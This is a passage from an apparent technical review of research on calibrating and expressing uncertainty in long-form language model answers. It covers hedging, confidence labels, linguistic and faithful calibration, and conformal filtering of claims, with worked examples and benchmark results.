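The trained model made about 21 fewer false claims per biography, but only six statements of uncertainty replaced them. Most of the improvement came from omitting claims, which also removed five correct ones.

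To check whether the hedges were justified, Yang and colleagues turned each hedged claim into a short question and asked the model directly. On biographies, the model failed to answer 81% of these questions correctly, so most of the hedges were justified. It failed only 55% on LongFact, where the original model was right far more often, so nearly half of the hedges there covered facts the model could state when asked. Hedging claims at random would still have done much worse, since only about 14% of the original model's claims on LongFact were false.

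Simply telling models to express uncertainty produced hedges that were almost as apt on biographies (77%) as those of trained models, but it raised the share of true claims only to 43.6%. Instructed models also tended to hedge about vague topics, such as someone's "early life", whereas trained models named specific details.

### Uncertainty in the reasoning only

*Only Say What You Know* trains a model to label each step of its reasoning "reliable" or "unreliable" and then write an answer from the reliable steps. The reader sees no confidence scores. For the training examples, VeriScore measured the share of supported claims in each step, and steps above a threshold counted as reliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer to remove or soften anything based on unreliable steps. For smaller models, a larger trained model corrected their outputs token by token in a second stage.

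The paper measured success with F1@K, which combines the share of claims that are supported with a capped count of supported claims. Averaged over five benchmarks, the first stage raised the score from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training Qwen3-14B to decline whole questions lowered its score to 44.2, because refusing a question also discards the supported claims the model could have made in answering it.

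The trained Qwen models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter, though their reasoning was at most 13% shorter. The measure only partly reflects the information lost, because supported claims beyond the target $K$ add nothing to the score.

Two experiments examined what the labels contribute. In the first, Qwen3-14B averaged 69.7 when it was trained on the same filtered answers without the labels, so about 40% of the gain came from learning to write more cautious answers. It averaged only 68.0 when it was trained with the labels but on the original, unfiltered answers. In the second, the researchers flipped labels in the finished reasoning. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter, so the labels do affect what the model writes. However, the labels have only two values, and the paper tested how well they rank reasoning steps but not whether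 they are calibrated.

### What does the model learn?

A model can score well on these tests without assessing its own knowledge of each fact. Suppose it writes 100 birth years of obscure people, of which 30 are right, and 100 nationalities, of which 95 are right. If it gives every birth year a confidence of 0.30 and every nationality 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85, higher than CURE reached on any benchmark. But its confidence scores don't distinguish the 30 correct birth years from the 70 wrong ones, so the AUROC among birth years alone is 0.50.

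Trained models may rely partly on such patterns. Statements about dates made up 26% of the trained Mistral model's hedges in LoGU and 39% of Llama's. Yang and colleagues also trained Llama on examples built from Mistral's mistakes. After both stages of training, the share of apt hedges was only two to three percentage points lower than with Llama's own examples. Yang and colleagues stress that a model's own examples were consistently better, but the drop should have been larger if the training mainly taught a model about gaps in its own knowledge. The small difference suggests that most of what Llama learned was not specific to Llama.

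Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model does. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. When the predictors could also see the answer being judged, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

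A record of many models' mistakes was more useful than a model's self-knowledge for predicting whether an answer was correct. Xiao and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on the right and wrong answers of eight models. It predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 when trained only on Llama's answers. The wording of an answer also helped with the prediction. A separate small model might therefore score the sentences of a long answer as well as the model that wrote them, but these tests scored each response as a whole.

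Confidence training can also teach a model to predict how consistent its answers would be. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that they would choose the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated at 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of training. Part of the increase may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the later figure uses a number read from the model's internal activity instead of a written one.

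One model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 between its confidence and its accuracy on new arithmetic topics, which closely resembled those in the training data. On new medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Consistency here means how strongly the model's probability was concentrated on one option, right or wrong. The model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

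This may be why LoVeC ranks sentences about as well as LUQ does. If training teaches a model to predict in one pass how far its samples would agree, the model no longer needs to sample, but it keeps the main weakness of sampling, high confidence in errors that every sample repeats. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and could also do so on other datasets. The models learned to track accuracy later, and could do so only on data close to the training data. A developer who wants a model to flag the drug doses it always gets wrong would probably need labelled examples about drug doses.

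## Calibrating a whole answer

Confidence in a whole answer can be expressed as a probability for each grade it might receive. Confidence scores for separate sentences don't measure how good the whole answer is, and averaging claim scores estimates only the share of claims that are true. A whole answer can also be judged by whether its readers can make well-calibrated predictions from it.

### A probability for every grade

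"70% confident" in a long answer can mean either that there is a 70% chance the answer is completely correct or that the model is certain the answer is 70% correct. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by assigning a probability to each grade on a scale, usually 0 to 5. On the paper's scale for factual questions, an answer graded 5 is completely correct and relevant, while one graded 3 has mostly correct facts but some errors or omissions.

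They also treat the answer's quality as a distribution, because graders can disagree. For two of their four tasks, GPT-4 graded each answer three times with a reference answer. They measured the model's confidence in two ways. In self-grading, the model grades its own answer ten times without seeing the reference. The other method compares the answer with further samples and treats each similarity as a grade, so an 80% overlap in claims counts as one grade of 4.

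An invented answer might have these two distributions:

| Grade | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ten self-gradings | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4's three gradings | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues compare such distributions with three metrics. ECE-M calculates a separate calibration error for each grade $s$ and weights it by how often that grade occurs:

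$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} P(Y=s)\,\text{ECE}_s$$

If a model is calibrated, 40% of the answers to which it assigns a 0.40 chance of a grade of 4 should get a 4. The second metric is the correlation between expected and actual grades across a dataset. Here the model's expected grade is 3.7 on average and GPT-4 gives 3.67, so the two nearly match.

The third, selective F1, tests whether confidence can be used to pick out good answers. Suppose a good answer is one with an average grade of at least 4, and the model accepts any answer to which it assigns more than a 50% chance of reaching that grade. It assigns this answer a 60% chance, but the average of GPT-4's grades is below 4, so accepting it counts as a mistake. The same answer therefore scores very well on one metric and badly on another.

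ECE-M can be misleading on its own because it treats grades as unrelated labels, so predicting a 3 for an answer that gets a 4 is as bad as predicting a 0. Suppose 20% of answers get a 5, 40% a 4, 30% a 3 and 10% a 2. A useless score that predicts 0 for every answer would have an ECE-M of 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.30. Similarly, on one dataset in the tests, sequence likelihood put nearly all its confidence on the lowest grade and had a correlation with quality of only 0.01, but its ECE-M was still slightly better than self-grading's (0.282 against 0.290).

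### Self-grading and agreement

The next table averages the results of five models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5.

| Task | Self-grading: ECE-M | Correlation | Agreement: ECE-M | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 0.290 | 0.16 | 0.183 | 0.47 |
| Questions with a list of answers | 0.428 | 0.22 | 0.262 | 0.39 |
| Explanations in simple language | 0.312 | 0.27 | 0.249 | 0.25 |
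| News summaries | 0.152 | 0.19 | 0.645 | 0.16 |

Agreement worked better on the two factual tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that it is harder to measure on open-ended tasks. For example, two good summaries of the same article can include different points, so low similarity doesn't necessarily mean that either summary is bad.

On the ambiguous questions, GPT-3.5 wrote the best answers but was the worst calibrated, with an ECE-M of 0.267 compared with 0.143 to 0.201 for the other models. It had the highest selective F1 on all four tasks, but that metric also rewards a model for writing more good answers.

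The scores were still useful in practice. In one experiment, Llama 2 13B answered a question if its confidence score was high enough, and otherwise the question went to GPT-4, which was more expensive. For the same number of GPT-4 calls, using agreement to choose which questions to send generally produced more good answers than choosing at random. A cruder score, the average word overlap between samples, did about as badly as random choice.

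The grades are only moderately reliable. GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.76 and 0.72 with the average grades of three people, on 75 answers from each of two datasets. Repeated grading by GPT-4 measures how much its own grades vary, which may differ from how much people's grades vary. A grade also combines accuracy with relevance, so someone who wants one fact from an answer graded 3 can't tell from the grade whether that fact is right.

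### Judging an answer by its reader

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, start from what someone does with an answer. A person asks for a paragraph $z$, reads it, and later faces a related question $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The reader's forecast $f(x,z)$ gives a probability to each possible answer. A model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. In the version that the experiments measure, the condition is

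$$P\bigl(y = \hat{y} \mid f(x,z)_{\hat{y}} = \beta\bigr) = \beta \quad \text{for every } \beta$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer that the reader thinks most likely. This avoids having to decide how correct a whole paragraph is, because each forecast concerns a single question.

Calibrated forecasts also support good decisions. Suppose a doctor counts a wrong diagnosis as a loss of 1 and the delay from ordering another test as a loss of 0.3. If the doctor's forecasts are calibrated, the threshold that minimizes average loss is 70%: the doctor should act on the leading diagnosis if its probability is higher than that, and otherwise order the test. The doctor can also estimate the average loss in advance.

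Training uses the logarithmic score of the reader's forecast, $\log f(x,z)_y$. In one example, the trained model wrote a paragraph about a classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples. It gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15% and other books the rest. *Treasure Island* is correct, so a reader who takes these figures literally gets a score of −0.29. If *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* had been correct, the score would have been −1.90. A paragraph that named only a wrong book would get −9.2, the lowest score the training allows.

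A model can't exploit this reward by making false claims with low confidence, because a paragraph scores well only if it leads the reader to the correct answer.

### Two training steps

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small base model from 2023, using questions from TriviaQA. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph and then trained the model in two steps:

1. **Summarising samples.** The base model writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude 2 combines each set into one paragraph that expresses confidence in each claim according to how many samples make it. The base model then trains on these summaries, so it learns to write in one attempt what would otherwise take eight samples.
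2. **Rewarding useful forecasts.** The model writes new paragraphs for 40,000 other requests. A simulated reader made of two small models lists the possible answers in each paragraph and assigns them probabilities, and reinforcement learning rewards paragraphs with a high logarithmic score.

The small models learned to imitate forecasts by Claude, which would have been too slow and expensive to use throughout training. All the readers, simulated and human, had instructions to ignore what they already knew about the correct answer.

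The main comparison was with a version of Llama trained to give correct answers, using the same questions. Each cell below gives accuracy followed by ECE.

| Test | Trained for correctness | After summaries | After reader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63%, 0.37 | 61%, 0.17 | 65%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 60%, 0.40 | 57%, 0.16 | 60%, 0.12 |
| Science exam questions | 56%, 0.44 | 55%, 0.31 | 57%, 0.21 |
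| Biomedical questions | 38%, 0.62 | 39%, 0.39 | 39%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, by claim | 40%, 0.60 | 44%, 0.30 | 47%, 0.27 |

The model trained for correctness writes without hedging, so its readers are nearly always fully confident and its ECE is simply its error rate. Almost any sensible hedging would lower it. The last two columns show the effect of the reader rewards more clearly, with ECE falling in every test without any loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA, the final model's ECE was about the same as for Claude's own summaries of eight samples (0.108 against 0.112), and on science questions it was lower (0.213 against 0.295).

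Calibration was worse on subjects further from the training questions. The biographies also needed confidence statements for many claims, whereas training had tested each paragraph on one question. An ECE of 0.27 is large, though GPT-4 did only somewhat better, at 0.21, when asked to add probabilities to its biographies. Some of the accuracy gain may come from vagueness, since Band and colleagues note that their models made more imprecise claims that still counted as correct.

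### Which reader, and which questions?

The definition depends on how the reader interprets the text. Suppose a model writes "I am fairly sure" before claims that are right 75% of the time. The model is calibrated for someone who takes the phrase to mean 75%, but someone who takes it to mean 90% will be overconfident by 15 percentage points. Percentages mostly avoid this problem, and the trained model used them often. To score the biographies, Claude translated phrases into probabilities with the help of a list from a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases. The list gives "possible" a probability of 0.30 and "likely" 0.75, but these are consensus figures and may not match a particular reader's interpretation.

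The human results are less independent of the simulated ones than they seem. Of 117 people who took a first qualifying test, 32 passed, and the 15 who did best on a second test became the readers. Both tests used only unambiguous examples. Band and colleagues later removed five of the 15 because their judgments no longer agreed well with Claude's. Even after this selection, the correlation between people's confidence and Claude's was only 0.63 for paragraphs from the final model, compared with 0.99 for the model that didn't hedge.

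Calibration depends on the questions asked as well as on the reader. Suppose paragraphs about scientists always leave a reader 80% confident in each of two details, the birth year and the birthplace. If the years are right 90% of the time and the places 70%, the reader is calibrated on an equal mix of questions about the two, but overconfident on questions about birthplaces alone. The trivia and science experiments tested each paragraph only on the question it was written to answer, so the results don't show whether its other details were calibrated.

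Actual readers also use what they already know. A specialist may discount a doubtful diagnosis that a patient accepts, so the same report can leave one calibrated and the other not.

### Words that match the model's own uncertainty

Faithful calibration instead aims for wording that reflects the model's uncertainty, whether or not the model is right. Suppose all twenty of a model's samples give Graz as Kepler's birthplace. Stating this flatly would be perfectly faithful but wrong. If the model learned from a fact-checker to add "but this is probably wrong", its answer would mislead fewer people, but the wording would no longer reflect how consistent its samples are.

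The two aims coincide when agreement between samples is calibrated, as it usually is for base models that answer short questions directly. They can conflict when a model makes the same errors across samples.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten datasets. For each claim in an answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how decisively the model had worded it, from 0 to 1. The model's own confidence was the share of twenty further samples that supported the claim, with half a point for a sample that didn't settle it. An answer with $N$ claims scores

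$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

The dataset score, cMFG, averages $F$ within each of ten confidence bins, then averages the bins with equal weight. This stops a model from scoring well just because it is usually confident and always sounds confident.

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedges even when the samples disagreed widely. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.50, because its confidence averages 0.50 across the equally weighted bins. The best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

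The MetaFaith method adds a prompt that describes the model as good at metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and gives examples of hedges. On PopQA, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to about 0.73. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time. Much of the gain came from the examples of hedges. Without the description of metacognition, between about half and four-fifths of the gain remained, depending on the model.

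A model can also get a cMFG of 0.75 when its wording carries no information about which claims are uncertain. This would happen if every answer made one claim and the model worded them all as fifty-fifty guesses, because the average gap would be 0.25. As with ECE, a good score needs to be paired with a measure of ranking.

### Factual calibration can reduce faithfulness

Liu and colleagues also tried three methods designed to match confidence to facts, on four models and four datasets. Without these methods, the cMFG scores were between 0.51 and 0.62. The scores fell to between 0.17 and 0.29 with Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method that has the model list facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, and to between 0.10 and 0.17 with SAR, which combines token weighting with a comparison of samples. Temperature scaling raised the score in eight of the 16 tests, lowered it in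 five and left it unchanged in three.

The result for SAR is hard to interpret. SAR scores existing text, so the drop probably reflects a mismatch between two measures of confidence rather than a change in how the model writes. The result for Fact-and-Reflection is better evidence of a conflict because the prompt changes what the model does. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, so these tests show that some factual calibration methods reduce faithfulness, but not whether training a model for factual calibration also does.

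### Rewarding a model for judging its own faithfulness

Some of the same researchers later trained models to be faithful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models write a confidence score for each sentence. They mainly rewarded scores that matched the agreement between samples. They gave smaller rewards for correctness, factual calibration and format, partly to limit any conflict between faithfulness and factual calibration.

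The new element is that the model also predicts how faithful its scores are. Let $F_{\text{gold}}$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to their agreement across samples, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ the model's own estimate of that share. The accuracy of the estimate is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Training multiplies the faithfulness part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$ for answers that are more faithful than the average answer to the same prompt. Suppose an answer's faithfulness reward is 0.10 above average and four of its five sentences are scored as faithful, so $F_{\text{gold}} = 0.8$. If the model predicted 0.9, the signal becomes 0.199. If it predicted 0.2, the signal becomes 0.164. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so accurate self-assessment doesn't improve their signal.

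In a second stage, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the scores as hedges. Developers can therefore change the style for a different audience without retraining the original model.

The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They used a revised version of cMFG, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Brier score compares agreement among samples to correctness.

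| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

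The small trained models expressed their own uncertainty more faithfully than the much more capable GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.61 and 0.70 with the MetaFaith prompt. The trained models also did about equally well at all levels of confidence, which a model could not do by hedging everything equally.

Metacognitive feedback improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 63% for Qwen but only 9% for Llama. Qwen's gain was large because ordinary training worked on PopQA, with a score of 0.75, but transferred badly to other tasks, with a score of only 0.20 on a test of recognising hallucinations.

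The Brier scores are mixed evidence of a conflict with factual calibration. Metacognitive feedback gave Llama a worse Brier score than ordinary reinforcement learning did (0.26 versus 0.20), but gave Qwen a better one (0.19 versus 0.26). Liu and colleagues call the trade-off inherent and say the right balance depends on the application. Someone checking a drug dose, for example, needs the factual probability.

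## Removing or weakening claims to meet a target error rate

A developer can edit answers so that a chosen share of them, such as 80%, contain no false claims, instead of telling readers how likely each claim is to be true. Conformal factuality does this by deleting every claim whose confidence score falls below a threshold, which is set using labelled answers. The scores can come from any method, including agreement across samples, and they don't have to be calibrated.

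### Finding the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted the method from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's output into a set of values that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The first step is to find, for each labelled answer, the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer about Kepler makes four claims, with these invented scores:

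| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| was German | 0.95 | true |
| became Tycho Brahe's assistant | 0.80 | true |
| was born in Graz | 0.55 | false |
| moved to Prague in 1600 | 0.40 | true |

If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, the lowest safe threshold is 0.55, the score of the false claim. That threshold also removes the true claim about Prague. In general, the lowest safe threshold $r_i$ of answer $i$ is the highest score of any false claim in it, or zero if it has none.

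The next step is to sort the safe thresholds of all $n$ labelled answers and take the $k$-th smallest. For a permitted error rate of $\alpha$,

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine labelled answers, with safe thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest threshold is 0.70. From then on, the developer deletes every claim that scores 0.70 or less from each new answer.

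This works because the unknown safe threshold of a tenth answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. In eight of those places it is no higher than 0.70, so the filter removes every false claim and the new answer has an 80% chance of being wholly correct. Using the seventh smallest threshold, 0.65, would make seven of the nine labelled answers (78%) wholly correct, but a new answer would have only a 70% chance of being so.

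With distinct thresholds, which a little random noise can ensure, the general guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

A stricter target requires more labelled answers. With a 95% target and only nine labelled answers, the method would need the tenth smallest of nine thresholds, which doesn't exist, so the only safe choice is to delete every claim. Avoiding this requires at least 19 labelled answers.

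The guarantee requires the labelled answers and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds if they are random draws from the same stream of requests, and the same model answers and scores them in the same way. The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, though with random scores the filter would have to delete far more. What matters about the scores is how well they rank claims, since rescaling them has no effect if their order stays the same.

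### Results on three datasets

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 biographies from FActScore, 50 search queries from Natural Questions and 50 competition problems from MATH. They labelled the claims by hand. They scored each claim by how many of five further samples supported it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. They then split the data randomly into halves 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The average share of wholly correct answers closely followed the target.

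The proportion of claims that had to be deleted depended on the task. Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors, and raising this to 80% meant deleting about half of the claims. On Natural Questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, from 78%. A similar rise on MATH, from 75%, required deleting only a tenth of the claims.

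One MATH problem was to find the sum $i^5 + i^{-25} + i^{45}$. GPT-4 gave the middle term as $i$ when it is $-i$, so its total was $3i$ instead of $i$. The filter deleted that step and the false total, which left two correct terms and meant the reader had to work out the third.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80% target is an average over questions. If three-quarters of the questions are about famous people and 90% of the filtered answers to those are wholly correct, the method meets the target even if only half of its answers about obscure people are correct.

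It is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers, whereas a developer usually labels one set and keeps the resulting threshold. For a target of 80%, the true rate for that threshold typically differs from the target by about eight percentage points with 25 labelled answers and about one point with 1,000.

Deleting every claim also satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured this problem in systems that search for evidence before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna searched Wikipedia up to three times per question, deciding after each search whether to continue, before writing an answer. A claim scored highly if it resembled a passage that closely matched the search query. The table shows how many answers still contained a claim after filtering, and how many of those had only supported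 claims.

| Target | Natural Questions: not empty | Of these, fully supported | TriviaQA: not empty | Of these, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100% | 65% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 78% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 85% | 74% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 89% | 51% | 96% |

At the 95% target on Natural Questions, five out of six answers were empty. Counting these as correct puts the overall rate above 95%, but about one in nine of the non-empty answers still contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee doesn't cover the non-empty answers separately. These results may be partly due to the score, since a sentence with the wrong year can resemble a passage as closely as one with the right year. The figures also come from only 60 questions per dataset.

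Finally, the guarantee relies on the labeller's judgement of which claims are correct. If the labeller wrongly marks one in ten of the filtered answers as correct, an 80% guarantee becomes a 70% guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' earlier labels, and they counted subjective claims as correct. Rehman and Yeh had each model check its own claims.

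### Different thresholds for different questions

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replaced the single threshold with one that depends on the question. They fit it by quantile regression, which uses an unequal penalty. For a target of 80%, a threshold that is too low by some amount costs four times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If the threshold has to be the same for every question, the penalty is lowest at the value that 80% of the safe thresholds don't exceed, much as before. If the formula also has a term for each group of questions,

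$$q(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{g}\beta_g\,\mathbb{1}[x \in g]$$

the target holds within each group as well as overall. Groups can overlap, so a question can belong to both "scientists" and "people born before 1900". No method can guarantee the target for every individual question without further assumptions or useless answers.

Cherian and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people. They allowed up to three false claims per biography because the available scores ranked these claims poorly. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The question-dependent threshold deleted more claims about rarely viewed people and fewer about popular ones, which kept the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity.

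In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) checked 77 overlapping groups within 8,541 biographies generated by each of two older 7-billion-parameter models. The ordinary method met its targets almost exactly over all biographies, but within groups it missed them by an average of up to 10 percentage points. Group-dependent thresholds reduced these misses for both models and all three confidence scores.

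The improvement was larger when Liu and Wu calibrated the scores of individual claims rather than whole biographies. After an ordinary correction of Llama 2's agreement scores, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points over all claims but 24 points in the worst group. Including group membership in the correction reduced the worst gap to about 8 points. They suggest that biographies were harder to correct partly because there were far fewer of them than claims.

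Setting a threshold for each group doesn't stop the filter from deleting too many claims, so Cherian and colleagues also improved the scores. On medical questions, they learned the combination of four existing scores that let the filter keep the most claims. At a 90% target, it still kept only 39% of the claims, compared with 24% when it used agreement between samples alone.

Their other remedy is to lower the target when a strict one would delete too much. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The method chooses a level for each question that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and shows the reader this level as the probability that all the remaining claims are correct. In the medical tests, the levels ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. GPT-3.5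 labeled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and language models had written many of the references.

### Keeping the steps a claim depends on

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. Suppose a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two results equal. If the filter deletes the second calculation, the equation that follows may be true but the reader can't see where it came from.

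Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore require every remaining step to follow from the problem, accepted facts and the steps before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each step to the steps it relies on. At each threshold, the filter removes the low-scoring steps and then any step that depends on a removed step. The labelled solutions again determine the threshold, but a solution now counts as correct only if it is also coherent.

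On MATH, this method made 90% of the solutions correct and coherent while keeping close to 80% of the steps. When it kept nearly 90% of the steps, 85% of the solutions were correct and coherent. The original filter missed its targets under this stricter definition.

The filtered solutions were also more useful as a starting point for another attempt. When GPT answered the problems from scratch, 28% of its answers were wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues then had it complete its own filtered solutions:

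| Target | Errors after the coherent filter | Errors after the original filter |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 11% | 17% |
| 85% | 14% | 19% |

The method needs text with a logical order. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) keeps answers coherent by sampling complete ones from the part of the model's distribution where the claims have high scores, rather than deleting parts afterwards. It calibrates how strict this selection must be. The resulting answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when their claims depended heavily on each other.

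### Making claims less specific

A model may have low confidence in the year in "born in 1947" but high confidence in the decade. Deleting the claim loses the decade too, while weakening it to "born in the 1940s" keeps the part that is likely to be right. Mohri and Hashimoto described their theory as replacing statements with less and less specific ones, but the version they tested could only delete claims.

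Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, built a method that rewrites the claims:

1. Sample 100 answers to a question and group them by meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the answers closest to it, such as nearby years or towns, until the set covers a chosen share of the samples.
3. Have a language model write a statement that is true of every answer in the set and of none outside it.
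4. Use questions with known answers to find how large the share must be for the statements to be correct at the target rate.

Suppose the samples give 1947 forty times, 1946 and 1943 fifteen times each, 1952 twenty times and 1961 ten times. Larger sets lead to vaguer statements:

| Years in the set | Share of samples | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 40% | born in 1947 |
| 1943, 1946, 1947 | 70% | born in the 1940s |
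| 1943, 1946, 1947, 1952 | 90% | born in the 1940s or 1950s |

The last step corrects, on average, for mistakes common to the samples. It can't use the sorted-threshold method, because a language model writes the statements and a vaguer one may not follow from the one before it. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead run a statistical test for each possible share, and accept only those for which they can reject the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit. The resulting guarantee is stronger in that, with high probability over the choice of labelled questions, the error rate stays within the limit for the share the developer uses.

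They tested the method on answers from Llama 3 8B, using GPT-4o to write the vaguer statements. When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, Llama most often named Kyiv, which is wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, but changing "central or eastern Ukraine" to "Ukraine" made it right. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, the rate of correct statements stayed close to the guaranteed minimum, so the method was not simply making statements too vague to be wrong. Declining to answer the least certain questions worked much less well on SimpleQA, where the model was rarely confident in its answers.

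With vague enough statements, the small model was correct more often than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. This is little evidence of which model knows more, because GPT-4o got credit only for specific answers, 38% of which were right. To measure how much information the vaguer statements lost, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme calculated how surprising each statement would be to someone who knew only the question. Surprise fell steadily as the statements covered more of the samples. Some statements also fit answers they weren't meant to cover. In a check of about 50 statements, 81% of the answers that a person judged consistent with a statement belonged to the intended set.

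Sampling 100 answers for each claim in a biography would take a lot of computation. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme therefore trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 rewritten answers to weaken a claim in one step to match a requested level of confidence, from "guess" to "certain". When it rewrote the claims in biographies, the share supported by Wikipedia rose with the requested level. The same model without this training followed the levels less consistently. Since the levels came from short questions, the formal guarantee doesn't carry over to biographies.

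*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies the same idea to long answers by replacing details whose confidence is below a threshold with more general ones. Raising the threshold makes the text more reliable but less detailed. As with deletion, correctness alone is a poor measure of the result, because a claim like "born in the twentieth century" is nearly always correct but seldom useful.

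### When the questions or the model change

In practice, new answers are often not exchangeable with the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, using models that received reference texts along with the questions. When they set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by the smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of wholly correct answers could fall below the target, especially on mathematics and at strict targets. Some scores seemed robust to this change, but that was because filtering with them deleted many more true claims, and they were not consistently robust with other models.

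Chen and colleagues also replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods that another language model wrote to resemble the tested model's errors. The share of wholly correct answers dropped sharply. Adding similar falsehoods to the labelled data brought results back to the target only if the developer didn't underestimate how common they would be, and the filter then left many more answers empty. It couldn't distinguish these falsehoods from true claims by their scores, so it had to remove both.

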